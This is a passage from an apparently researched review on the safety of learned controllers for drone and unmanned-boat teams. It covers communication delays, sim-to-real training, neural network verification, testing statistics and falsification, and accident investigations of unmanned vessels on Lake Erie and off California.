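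A long gap between messages can also leave the filter with no safe command. If two stationary boats are 10 metres apart and must stay at least 5 metres apart, the sphere uses up the spare 5 metres after about 4.5 seconds. Book and Bradley therefore set a maximum time between messages, and a vehicle sends one earlier if it calculates that a neighbour will soon need it. In simulated pursuits, their drones had no collisions and sent 77.5 per cent fewer messages than with the comparison methods. Sending fewer messages would help underwater, where sending sound uses power and shortens missions, as *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* notes.

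The proof assumes that the filter always finds a permitted command and that the barrier condition holds whenever a new message arrives. The method doesn't ensure the second assumption. If a message reveals that a neighbour has turned towards the vehicle, the calculated closing speed jumps. Book and Bradley also simulated an idealised network. If a real one lost a message, the sender would wrongly count its neighbour as up to date. Most earlier safety analyses of delayed control also assumed that no messages get lost, according to *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026).

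Message delays are still a problem when drones share planned paths instead of positions. Bao, Du and colleagues point out in *ESCAPE* that if a drone changes its plan and the message is late, its neighbours keep avoiding the old path.

The effect of a delay depends on the encounter. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested 150 simulated drones. Raising the delay from one second to five reduced the success rate from about 96 to just over 92 per cent in two scenarios where conflicts developed slowly. The rate fell noticeably more in a third scenario, where opposing drones had less time to react.

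### Vessels that don't behave like the simulated ones

A policy trained in simulated traffic can learn behavior that doesn't suit real traffic. In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to steer a 17-ton unmanned vessel. The other vessels in their simulator followed set routes at constant speed and never reacted, so the policy had to learn to do all the avoiding. On the water, a human skipper may also give way, and the two vessels could turn into each other's path.

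A designer can instead allow for everything another vessel could do, as Krasowski and Althoff do for emergencies. This takes a lot of room and still fails if the other vessel turns more sharply than the designer assumed.

### Training in many slightly wrong simulators

System identification reduces the gap between simulation and reality by measuring the real vehicle and fitting the simulator to it. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings between training runs, so the policy learns to handle a range of conditions meant to include the real ones.

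Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (*One Net to Rule Them All*, 2025) tested both on a small racing drone. They estimated its properties from manual flights, then trained policies with different amounts of random variation around these estimates. They also trained a final, general policy on a range wide enough to include a second, larger drone. The table shows how many gates the small drone passed in 12 seconds.

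| Variation in training | Gates in simulation | Gates in real flights |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 46 | 5–7 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 |
| Range covering both drones | 42 | 31 |

System identification alone was not enough. The policy trained without variation was among the best in simulation but soon missed the gates in reality. Training with 10 per cent variation fixed most of this. Wider variation brought the real results closer to the simulated ones but made the drone slower. The general policy passed about a fifth fewer gates than the one trained with 10 per cent variation.

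The researchers flew each policy three times, for a total of 36 seconds. The battery was full for the first flight and nearly empty for the last, but the policy trained with 10 per cent variation lost only one gate. This is encouraging evidence that a policy can tolerate changes in the vehicle, although only one drone flew at a time.

Measuring a vehicle more accurately reduces the need to randomise its simulation. *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) uses precise system identification for its quadrotor and randomises only the surroundings and the properties that are hard to measure, such as aerodynamic coefficients. *E2E-Fly* (2026) combines system identification and randomisation with simulated sensor noise and delay compensation, and its simulated and real responses matched closely.

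Randomisation covers only what the designer thinks to vary. For example, varying a drone's drag won't reproduce the downwash from a teammate. Training also usually improves average performance over the randomised range, so a policy can still fail in a rare combination of conditions. A robust barrier has to hold in the worst case within its range, so it becomes unusable if that range is very wide.

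### What a wider margin costs

The simplest remedy for all these errors is to keep further from obstacles, and *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) gives an idea of how much further. The researchers tested a policy in a more detailed simulator than the one it had trained in. Over 100 flights, the drone's position typically differed by 37 centimetres between the two simulators, but its deepest intrusion into an obstacle was 9.7 centimetres. They suggest enlarging the obstacles during training to allow for this. In a test with a real quadrotor, it reached all 12 of its goals, with one intrusion of 8 centimetres.

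A margin of 10 centimetres would have covered both cases and is easy to accommodate in most places. But another flight could be worse than any of the 100 flights, and larger vehicles with poorer data need much larger margins.

The two boats from the barrier example show what these margins cost. They are 10 metres apart, and the gain is 0.5.

| Required distance | Added margin | Highest permitted closing speed |
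|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 m | 0 m | 1.9 m/s |
| 7 m | 2 m | 1.3 m/s |
| 9 m | 4 m | 0.5 m/s |

If the boats also had to allow for the 4 metres lost to delay in the drone example, their speed would fall by three quarters. If the same distances applied to piers, a boat would need a gap 18 metres wider than itself, instead of 10, and could not use narrower channels.

A fixed margin always has this drawback. A margin that grows with uncertainty, like Book and Bradley's sphere, avoids it almost entirely while messages are recent. The growing margin seems better when the vehicle can estimate its own uncertainty reliably, but if a sensor fails and reports a steady, wrong value, the margin would be too small.

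### Sim2Sea on real water

Cui and colleagues trained their policy on two simulated maps, each 2 kilometres square, with three fixed and three moving obstacles. One map followed a coast, and the other led through a breakwater into a port. The current's main direction and strength changed between runs, and the current fluctuated slightly during each run. The policy received recent observations, from which it could learn to infer how the current was moving the vessel.

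An action mask removed headings that would lead to a collision within a set time. The paper gives five control steps as an example. The real vessel makes one decision per second and travels at a fixed 10 knots, so five steps would take five seconds and cover about 26 metres. This is a short distance for a 17-ton vessel, so the policy has to steer away from hazards well before the mask applies.

In simulation, the vessel reached its goal in 93 per cent of runs along the coast and 90 per cent of runs into the port. These figures would be consistent with 30 runs on each map, with two failures along the coast and three into the port. The success rates were 70 and 67 per cent for a planner with no learned parts, and 83 and 77 per cent for a policy with the COLREGs in its reward.

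The researchers then ran the policy on the real vessel without retraining it. The vessel reached its destinations without a collision, and they believe this is the first such success with a vessel of this size. Other real ships were present, and the system received their positions by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but the coastlines and fixed obstacles existed only on the computer's chart. An operator stayed aboard, ready to take over.

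In the trial, a policy trained without random currents kept swinging from side to side. Another policy, which received no history, steered erratically and collided. The mask couldn't prevent this because it is based on the assumption that the vessel changes heading instantly. For a heavy vessel, both training with random currents and giving the policy its history seem to matter.

Cui and colleagues don't report the number of real runs, the hours on the water, the closest distances to other ships or how often the operator intervened. The trial is good evidence that such a transfer can work, but it gives no basis for estimating a failure rate.

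### When the link drops

A vehicle that loses contact with its team needs a behaviour that is safe without communication. A quadrotor could hover, and a boat could slow down and rely on radar. The vehicle also has to notice the loss in time. If messages are due every two seconds, it may take the vehicle two seconds to notice that one is missing. Two drones closing at 8 metres per second cover 16 metres in that time, and they still need enough space to stop.

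Stopping isn't always safe, because a stopped boat drifts and an underwater vehicle that surfaces may come up beneath another vessel. An operator may also be unable to intervene. In *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research*, the operator can abort a mission with an acoustic command, but the acoustic link is unreliable. Each vehicle therefore needs its own timer and fallback.

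Another option is to train the team to work without a communication link. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) did this with five drones in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*. One drone, the leader, had the route. The other four did not have the destination and could not identify the leader, so they learned to stay near their neighbours without hitting them. Each drone detected the others with a laser scanner, helped by reflective tape on their bodies. All the computing ran on board, unlike in the Crazyflie experiments described earlier.

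The swarm flew at two indoor and three outdoor sites without retraining or collisions. The average distance between the closest two drones was 1.3 to 1.6 metres, depending on the flight. But the researchers report only one flight per site, and a system that failed on 45 per cent of flights would still have a one in twenty chance of completing all five.

Their simulations show more clearly where the method struggles. The swarm succeeded in 97 per cent of runs among pillars 5 metres apart, but in only 72 per cent of runs in a realistic forest, where the best of three alternative methods succeeded in 31 per cent. With ten followers instead of four, success among the pillars fell to 46 per cent. The scanner covers little of the space below the drone, so the drones stay at similar heights and the flock spreads sideways. The flock with ten followers was 4.6 metres across, which left almost no room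 in a 5-metre gap.

Other swarms also flew without retraining in 2026. The drones in *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surrounded a moving target outdoors without colliding. They shared estimates of their own positions and the target's, so the flights don't show how well the drones would cope without a communication link.

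*Learning safe and decentralized flight for aerial swarms in dynamic complex environments* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned policy with a model predictive controller. The policy turns laser scans into short-range commands, and the controller carries them out within safety limits while correcting for disturbances. The team flew the system in a 2025 robotics competition and in swarm flights. Leaving disturbances to the controller seems sensible because it can respond to a gust that never occurred in training. However, the controller's safety still depends on its model.

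### Errors that someone introduces on purpose

Some errors in a vehicle's data may be deliberate, and a safety margin based on ordinary sensor noise may not cover them. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) found in simulated tests that small errors introduced into some agents' observations raised the safety cost of policies trained to be safe, while the team's reward stayed normal. An operator who watched only the mission's progress would therefore miss the problem. Operators also need to monitor the distances between vehicles, preferably with sensors that the policy doesn't use.

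## Verification and testing before deployment

Monitoring the distances between vehicles reveals a fault only once two of them have come too close. Engineers prefer to find faults before deployment. To do so, they need to check that the neural network computes what its designers claim, for example that it never turns left when another boat is close on the left. They also need to check that a vehicle stays safe when this network steers it for a whole mission, and that a team stays safe when every vehicle in it runs such a network.

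Verifying a network's decisions doesn't guarantee that the vessel it steers will be safe, or that a group of such vessels will be. A network may always command a turn away from a nearby boat, but too late for a vessel that takes a minute to respond. In a group of eight vessels that can each avoid any single neighbour, the others may still trap the one in the middle.

### Calculating with ranges

Testing a neural network on even a million inputs misses the inputs in between. A verifier is a program that proves or disproves claims about the network by calculating with whole ranges of inputs.

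A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b), where a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest possible value of 2a − b is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, and the largest is 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. Both are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and these two calculations are enough to bound the output between 1.2 and 1.8 for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

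The verifier passes these ranges through each later layer to the output. The final range contains every output the network can produce, but it is usually too wide, as *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) notes. For example, a second neuron might compute ReLU(a + b), which lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and a neuron in the next layer might subtract this output from the first neuron's. Using only the two ranges, the verifier calculates that the result lies between 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5 and 1.8 − 1.3 = 0.5. But the first neuron outputs 1.2 only when a is 0.9, and the second outputs 1.7 only when a is 1.1, so the two can't happen together. The true result is a − 2b, which lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

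The calculated range is 1.0 wide, but the true range is 0.6 wide. If six layers in a row each stretched the range by this factor, the final range would be about 21 times too wide.

Loose bounds can stop a verifier from proving a true claim, though they never let it prove a false one. Suppose the claim is that the result never falls below −0.4. This is true, but the range from −0.5 to 0.5 doesn't prove it. The verifier can then split the range of input a and bound the result separately for 0.9 to 1.0 and for 1.0 to 1.1. The lower bounds become −0.4 and −0.3, which proves the claim.

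Another remedy is to pass the formula 2a − b forward instead of a range, which gives the exact answer in this example. This is harder when a neuron's sum can be either positive or negative, because ReLU then needs a separate formula for each sign. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a 91-digit number. Good verifiers therefore use approximate formulas where possible and split into cases only when necessary.

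### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing in the 2010s. Its advice came from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified aircraft computers. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

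Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A separate network covers each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (2017) points out that such tests can't prove a network has no faults, because its inputs vary continuously. The paper introduces a verifier, also called Reluplex, and applies it to ten claims about the networks. The verifier took a little over five hours to prove one of these claims, that the network advises a strong right turn if an aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The longest proof for a single network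 took 50 hours, and some attempts ran out of time.

One failed claim was that "no turn" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It was false for 35 networks, but the researchers decided that the claim was too strict and the networks' behaviour was acceptable, since they tend to repeat their previous advice. Another violation exposed an inconsistency between a network and the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

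How long a proof takes depends heavily on the range of inputs it covers. At one test point, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that input errors of up to 0.01 wouldn't change the network's advice, and four hours to prove the same for errors of up to 0.1.

### Where verifiers stand

Verifiers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, including the one that had taken 50 hours, with a limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved 139 claims and found violations of the other 47. Some of the speed comes from better hardware, since the leading tools run on graphics processors.

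The competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 25 sets of tasks. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of the 3,373 tasks in the main track.

The table shows some of the tasks closest to drones and boats, plus one of the hardest sets. "Settled" means the best tool either proved the claim or found a violation.

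| Network | Inputs | What each claim covers | Settled |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | A broad class of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 6 | A region of its states | 80 of 80 |
| Learned safety certificates | 2–6 | Every state within stated limits | 12 of 12 |
| Object recognition for indoor robots | 5,376 | Tiny camera movements | 99 of 100 |
| Image classifiers trained to be robust | 3,072 or more | Tiny changes to one image | 38 of 60 |

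Verifiers can handle thousands of inputs, but only if each input varies very little. In the object-recognition task, the camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre, which a drone flying at one metre per second covers in a hundred-thousandth of a second. The networks verified for a large part of the situations a vehicle could meet have about six inputs. A policy that reads a laser scanner has far more, and it needs to be verified over wide ranges of all of them.

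Verifiers also give wrong answers. The winning tool gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had written it in two months with an AI coding assistant. But organisers can usually catch a false proof only if another tool finds a violation. In one set of tasks with violations hidden from the standard search method, α,β-CROWN found 45 and some other tools found none.

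Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a vehicle's computer rounds numbers, so a property proved by a tiny margin may fail on board. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. For a safety-critical vehicle, such proofs seem more valuable than further gains in verifier speed, because a small independent program could check each one.

### From one decision to a whole voyage

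A proof about ACAS Xu covers a single piece of advice, so it doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart. Closed-loop reachability analysis examines the network and the vehicle together. It starts with a set of possible states and bounds the commands the network could issue there. It then uses a motion model to calculate the set of states the vehicle could be in one step later, and repeats the process from that set. If none of these sets touches the danger zone, the vehicle is safe for the period covered, as long as the model is right.

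*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes proofs of this kind for two simplified systems inspired by the ACAS X family. The real systems were still under development and not fully public.

The main difficulty is that errors build up from step to step. Suppose a boat is between 10 and 12 metres from a pier, and each second its policy moves it forward by a fifth of the remaining distance. It never reaches the pier, and after six seconds it is between 2.6 and 3.1 metres away.

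A simple reachability program gets a different answer because it combines distances and speeds that this policy would never allow together. In the first second, the boat moves between 2.0 and 2.4 metres. The program subtracts the longest move from the shortest starting distance, 10 − 2.4 = 7.6, and the shortest move from the longest starting distance, 12 − 2.0 = 10, even though a boat closer to the pier moves more slowly. The true range is 8 to 9.6 metres. After six seconds, the program's range extends 10 centimetres past the face of the pier, so it can't rule out a collision.

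Splitting the starting range into ten parts helps, but the false alarm returns after 12 seconds. Every additional six seconds or so requires about ten times as many parts, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the length of the voyage. More sophisticated methods track how distance and speed are related, which slows this growth.

Each additional vehicle multiplies the number of cases to check. Two position coordinates, a heading and a speed describe a simple boat. Splitting the range of each into ten parts gives 10,000 combinations for one boat, 100 million for two and 10³² for eight. Using relative positions, as in the air-taxi example, removes a few variables, but far too many combinations remain. No published proof discussed here covers a whole team of neural networks over a mission.

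Verifying the network separately and using the result in the proof of the whole system can reduce the work. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports 177 input regions in which an ACAS Xu network provably avoids wrong advice, though in 52 of them the proof rules out only particular kinds of mistake. Each region can serve as a contract, so when the aircraft's situation lies within it, the rest of the proof can rely on that guarantee without analysing the network again. Inputs outside these regions need a separate argument.

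### Checking a learned barrier everywhere

A barrier function avoids the growing horizon. It replaces many steps from a few starting states with a single step from every state. Two claims are enough:

- every state that the barrier classifies as safe really is free of collisions;
- from every such state, the policy's next command leads to another state that the barrier classifies as safe.

If both claims hold, a vehicle that starts in a safe state remains safe indefinitely, under the motion model.

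Checking the claims on samples is not enough. If the barrier is wrong in one ten-millionth of the state space, a million random samples have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. A policy that takes shortcuts to save time may steer into that region because little there constrains it.

The learned safety certificates in the 2026 competition test both claims over an entire bounded state space. The designers combine the certificate, the policy and the motion model into one large network so that an ordinary verifier can analyse them together. Three tools settled all 12 tasks and found six certificates valid and six invalid. Each control problem has an initial and a fine-tuned certificate, so perhaps the initial ones failed and the fine-tuned ones passed, but Ladner and colleagues don't report the results separately.

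The quadrotor tasks work similarly. They concern a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must fall at every step, like the energy of a marble settling in a bowl. Two tools resolved all 80 tasks, and no other tool proved any. The quadrotor moves in only two dimensions, and a small neural network approximates its equations of motion, so a proof applies only to that approximation.

These results are encouraging for one vehicle, but the barriers for large teams are much harder to check. In GCBF+, a drone in two dimensions receives two numbers for each neighbour's relative position and usually two for its velocity, so seven neighbours make 28 numbers, before counting obstacles. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives a million cases to check with six inputs and 10²⁸ with 28. The barrier also changes when the neighbours move, and their commands depend on their own neighbours, so a proof would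 have to include the neighbours' neighbours as well. For now, designers of such barriers have to rely on tests.

### How many clean runs are enough

Testing can put an upper bound on the failure rate, but it can't show that failures are impossible. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all free of failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is about 3/n when n is large.

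To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one mission in 1,000 fails, a team needs about 3,000 missions without a failure. At 20 minutes each, these take 1,000 hours. If one mission fails, the team needs about 4,700 in total. Even 1.5 million simulated encounters without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of two in a million.

Shankar and colleagues' drone reached the deck in all 51 trials, but by the exact formula, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5.7 per cent. This bound treats the trials as alike, although the drone used motion capture in 31 and its own camera in 20. For the camera landings alone, the bound is about 14 per cent. In two trials, the drone was above the speed limit when its motors cut out. If those count as failures, the bound for all 51 trials is about 12 per cent.

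The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. A hundred flights on one calm afternoon provide little evidence of how the system performs on windy days. A mission with eight boats counts as one trial, not eight, because the boats share weather and react to one another.

Repeating scenarios in simulation can also make test results look stronger than they are. Krasowski and Althoff recorded no collisions in 6,000 test runs with policies trained under their action mask. If the runs were independent, this would put the collision rate below 0.05 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the runs covered only 600 encounters, each repeated with ten policies, so 0.5 per cent is a more cautious limit. Both limits apply only to encounters generated in the same way, with ships that hold an almost steady course.

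### Searching for failures

Random testing becomes inefficient as a policy improves, because nearly every test passes. Falsification searches for scenarios that make the policy fail. A program runs a scenario, measures how close the policy came to violating its specification, changes the scenario to reduce that margin, and repeats the process.

In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) applied falsification to a simulated vessel that must give way under the COLREGs. The search controls a second vessel, which must also obey the rules, so that any violation is the learned policy's fault. The specification comes largely from Krasowski and Althoff's formulas.

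A rule such as "in a crossing encounter, turn right" holds automatically if no encounter occurs. The search therefore first steers the second vessel towards an encounter, then reduces the margin by which the first vessel obeys the rule.

The researchers convert all margins into time so that they can compare those measured in different units. At a top speed of 15 metres per second, a margin of 150 metres becomes 10 seconds. Without this conversion, a large number of metres could hide a small but critical angle.

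#### Training on the failures

Earlier studies of ships mostly used such searches to test finished controllers. Müller and colleagues feed the results back into training. In each round, the program searches for 16 new scenarios, with up to 320 attempts for each, and adds them to a pool of 1,024, where they replace the oldest. The policy trains on scenarios from this pool. The pool needs new scenarios because the policy changes during training, and a scenario it failed earlier may no longer be difficult.

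Three search methods were compared with ordinary training on random scenarios, with ten policies trained each way. The table gives average results, and its last column gives the range across the three search methods.

| Test scenarios | Measure | Ordinary training (%) | Training on failures (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random | Had to give way | 21.0 | 33.1–37.6 |
| Random | Gave way correctly when required | 78.3 | 89.2–90.0 |
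| Random | Reached the goal | 75.1 | 44.3–46.7 |
| From falsification | Had to give way | 66.1 | 47.1–49.8 |
| From falsification | Gave way correctly when required | 35.9 | 71.7–73.3 |

Training on failures made the policies much better at giving way, especially in difficult encounters. But they reached their goals far less often in random traffic, which the abstract doesn't mention. They also made larger evasive turns. In the difficult scenarios, every kind of policy reached its goal in fewer than a third of runs.

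The benefit in ordinary traffic is also smaller than it first appears, because these policies got into more encounters and so had more chances to break a rule. Over all random runs, the share with a violation fell only from 4.3 per cent to between 3.4 and 3.7 per cent, which is less than the typical variation between policies trained in the same way. In the difficult scenarios, the share fell from 42.4 per cent to just over 13 per cent.

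The difficult scenarios came from the training pools, so the new policies may have been trained on some of them. The random test is fairer and, if anything, favours ordinary training, because the researchers had tuned the training settings for that method.

Falsification is useful for finding weaknesses, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that a policy is safe. It also can't give a failure rate, because it deliberately picks unusual situations. The policies still get about one in ten required manoeuvres wrong in random traffic, so they aren't safe enough to operate alone. Müller and colleagues recommend adding a safeguard. They tested only two vessels in open water, partly because the rules for more than two can conflict.

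### Estimating the rate of rare failures

Rare-event simulation can estimate a failure rate from deliberately difficult tests. Suppose another ship turns towards ours at the last moment in one encounter in 10,000, and our ship collides in a fifth of those encounters and in no others. The true rate is then one collision in 50,000 encounters, so ordinary simulation would need an average of 50,000 runs to produce one collision.

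A rare-event simulation makes the other ship turn in half of the runs, which is 5,000 times as often as in reality, and counts each resulting collision as 1/5,000 of a collision. In 1,000 runs, there are about 100 collisions. Together they count as 0.02 collisions, which again gives a rate of one collision per 50,000 runs.

The method saves a great deal of computing, but its estimate is accurate only if the figure of one in 10,000 is accurate. If ships turn ten times as often as assumed, the collision rate is ten times as high. The estimate also leaves out any kind of failure that the designer didn't include.

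### Which situations the tests cover

A large number of tests may include few situations in which a given rule applies. With ordinary training, Müller and colleagues' vessel had to give way in 21 per cent of random runs, so 10,000 runs tested the rule only about 2,100 times. Counting all the runs would give a compliance rate of 95.7 per cent, although the policy broke the rule in more than a fifth of the encounters where it applied. A test report should therefore state how often each rule applied.

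Standard scenarios make it easier to compare controllers. Patil and colleagues tested their planner on the Imazu encounters, a set of geometric arrangements of ships that many maritime studies use. They plan further tests under varied environmental conditions in a larger simulator that they are developing with the American Bureau of Shipping. These conditions matter because a controller can pass every arrangement in calm water and fail one in a cross-current. A fixed set also becomes a weaker test once designers tune their controllers to it.

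A sensible test plan covers the main types of encounter evenly and uses falsification to search for failures within each, because there are too many combinations to test them all. Ten values for each of five features of an encounter give 100,000 scenarios, and a third ship with four features of its own multiplies this by 10,000.

### What an update does to old evidence

Retraining changes a network's weights, and even a small change can alter its behaviour in situations nobody was trying to fix. After retraining, the 3,000 clean missions are evidence about a policy that is no longer on board. If a fleet updates its policy every month, it may never collect enough missions with any one version. (For what regulators ask for, see "Accidents, certification and law".)

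Some evidence is easy to renew after an update. A computer can repeat a two-minute proof every time, which was hardly practical when the proof took 50 hours. Engineers can also keep every scenario in which an earlier version failed and test each new version on all of them.

They could also try to prove that the old and new networks never differ by more than a small amount, so that some of the old evidence carries over. The 2026 competition's format for stating claims can describe two networks at once. However, when the Reluplex researchers compared two copies of a network side by side, the number of neurons doubled, and they succeeded only with small networks.

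Changing the hardware has the same effect as changing the software. A heavier battery or a slower camera leaves the neural network's weights unchanged, but the vehicle no longer matches the motion model used in the proof.

### Verifying the policy or the filter

Engineers can try to verify the policy itself, or they can verify only a small component around it, such as a safety filter, an action mask, or the monitor and backup in a run-time assurance system.

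A policy verified to be safe on its own doesn't depend on a second component to catch its mistakes, and no filter interferes with its plans. The verifier can also find faults before deployment, as Reluplex did, and engineers can use them to improve the policy. This strategy suits small networks that have few inputs and clearly stated claims to check, such as those in ACAS Xu or one that only sets a drone's vertical speed. However, engineers have to repeat the verification after every update, and nobody has managed it for a learned policy that handles a crowded team.

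For today's teams, verifying the filter seems a better strategy than verifying the policy, mostly for practical reasons. A barrier based on braking distance can be written in one line, and an engineer can check it by hand. Designers can make the policy as large as they like and retrain it without invalidating the proof. Krasowski and Althoff's action mask also checks only the commands available in the present situation, while a verifier has to cover every situation in advance.

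However, the filter's proof depends on correct positions, an accurate motion model and the existence of a safe command, and it may cover only two vessels. Engineers can compare the model's predictions with recorded ship movements, but this too tests only a sample of cases. Even if the filter's formula is correct, the software can run too slowly on board or contain a programming error. A perfect filter also doesn't ensure that the team completes its mission.

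Most of these gaps require tests of the complete system, with the filter and policy running together on the real vehicle. Engineers have to repeat those tests after a policy update because the updated policy can lead the team into situations where the filter has no safe command, even though the filter's proof still holds.

If the filter uses a learned barrier, the small component is itself a neural network. Engineers then have to verify it over every state in which it could operate, and the tools of 2026 cannot do this for a drone with seven neighbours.

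## Accidents, certification and law

Tests of a complete system should include the people who monitor it and the traffic around it. Accidents with unmanned boats on Lake Erie and off California show what can go wrong with monitoring and in traffic. None of them has been publicly attributed to a learned policy. The boat on Lake Erie couldn't make navigational decisions, and nobody has said publicly whether the software on the boats off California was learned. The accidents still hold lessons for learned policies, which would have depended on the same sensors, radio links and operators.

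### A research boat that was hard to see

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot (14-metre) motorboat ran over an unmanned research boat about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was using the research boat to collect water samples. The research boat was nearly 5 metres long and shaped like a surfboard. Only about 30 centimetres of its hull showed above the water, and the waves were about 90 centimetres high.

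Schuler (2026) explains in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* that the research boat was in "adapted hold" mode, in which it automatically returned to a preset waypoint whenever it drifted more than 150 feet (46 metres) away. Its remote pilot was working from home and its cameras were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. The motorboat hit it at about 20 knots. The impact destroyed the research boat, worth about $186,000, and threw the motorboat's operator to the deck, causing minor injuries.

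The operator had six decades of boating experience but never saw the research boat. Swanson (2026) reports in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* that his boat had no AIS, the radio system that broadcasts ships' positions, and that its radar mast was folded down. The law didn't require him to use either. An AIS receiver would have shown him the research boat, but radar might not have, because fibreglass reflects radar poorly. The research boat had no way to sound a warning.

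The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings on 27 October 2026. It concluded that the research boat was too hard to detect for an area with so much recreational traffic, and that it was operating without a proper lookout. The NTSB made six recommendations:

- The US Coast Guard should develop national standards for unmanned vessels, covering how easily others can detect them, how well they avoid collisions and how safely they navigate.
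- The Coast Guard should write those standards into federal regulations.
- NOAA should require its unmanned vessels to be detectable by other vessels in the area.
- NOAA should test this with the kinds of vessel they are likely to meet.
- NOAA should match remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, operating area and mode.
- SeaTrac, the manufacturer, should make this model easier to detect.

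Most of these recommendations are about whether others can detect the vehicle, while research on collision avoidance is mostly about whether the vehicle can detect others.

The Coast Guard has been slow to act. Swanson quotes the NTSB as saying that the Coast Guard drafted one policy document on unmanned vessels in 2020 and had been working on another since 2021, but had published neither by the time of the report. A Coast Guard officer has argued that unmanned boats don't comply with existing rules on keeping a proper watch.

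#### Would a safety filter have helped?

A safety filter would have made no difference to the research boat as NOAA operated it that evening. A filter needs the positions of nearby vessels, but the cameras were off and the motorboat wasn't transmitting its position.

With a working camera and software to recognise boats, a filter might have prevented the collision. At 20 knots, the motorboat covered 10.3 metres per second. If the research boat had to move 10 metres sideways to avoid it, at 1 metre per second, it would have needed ten seconds, so it had to detect the motorboat at least 103 metres away. Waves three times as high as its visible hull could have made detection at that range difficult.

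The filter also couldn't have relied on the motorboat to make half of the avoidance maneuver, because the motorboat's operator hadn't seen the research boat. A filter that assumed the motorboat would hold its course and speed would have been correct in this case.

Turning on the cameras without adding a filter might not have been enough either. If the cameras had shown the motorboat from 500 metres away, it would have been in view for about 49 seconds. A pilot who glanced at the screen once every five minutes would have had roughly a one in six chance of seeing it in time to act. An alarm that called the pilot whenever a boat approached would have been much better.

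The Coast Guard's own trial on the Great Lakes used far more equipment and closer monitoring. From April to November 2026, the Coast Guard operated six 33-foot drone boats with radar, AIS and a camera, and human pilots controlled them remotely around the clock, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026).

### Two accidents in US Navy tests

In July 2025, a drone boat made by Saronic stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, one made by BlackSea Technologies hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed in the water beyond. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and described it in a report carried by TRT World. The moving boat hit a wave just before the impact and appeared to continue on course afterwards, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone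 Boat Collision off California* (2025).

A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, a support boat was towing another BlackSea drone boat out of a harbour when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. It capsized the support boat and threw the captain into the water. The Navy stopped the test early and called the Coast Guard and harbour patrol for help, DefenseScoop reported. The captain was unhurt.

The towed boat's engine was supposed to be in neutral and its autonomy mode off, according to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The Maritime Executive reports that someone accidentally sent a command that turned the engine on.

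There is little evidence about what caused the accidents. One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. Reuters also reported that the Pentagon had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety. The pause alone doesn't show that the company's software was at fault.

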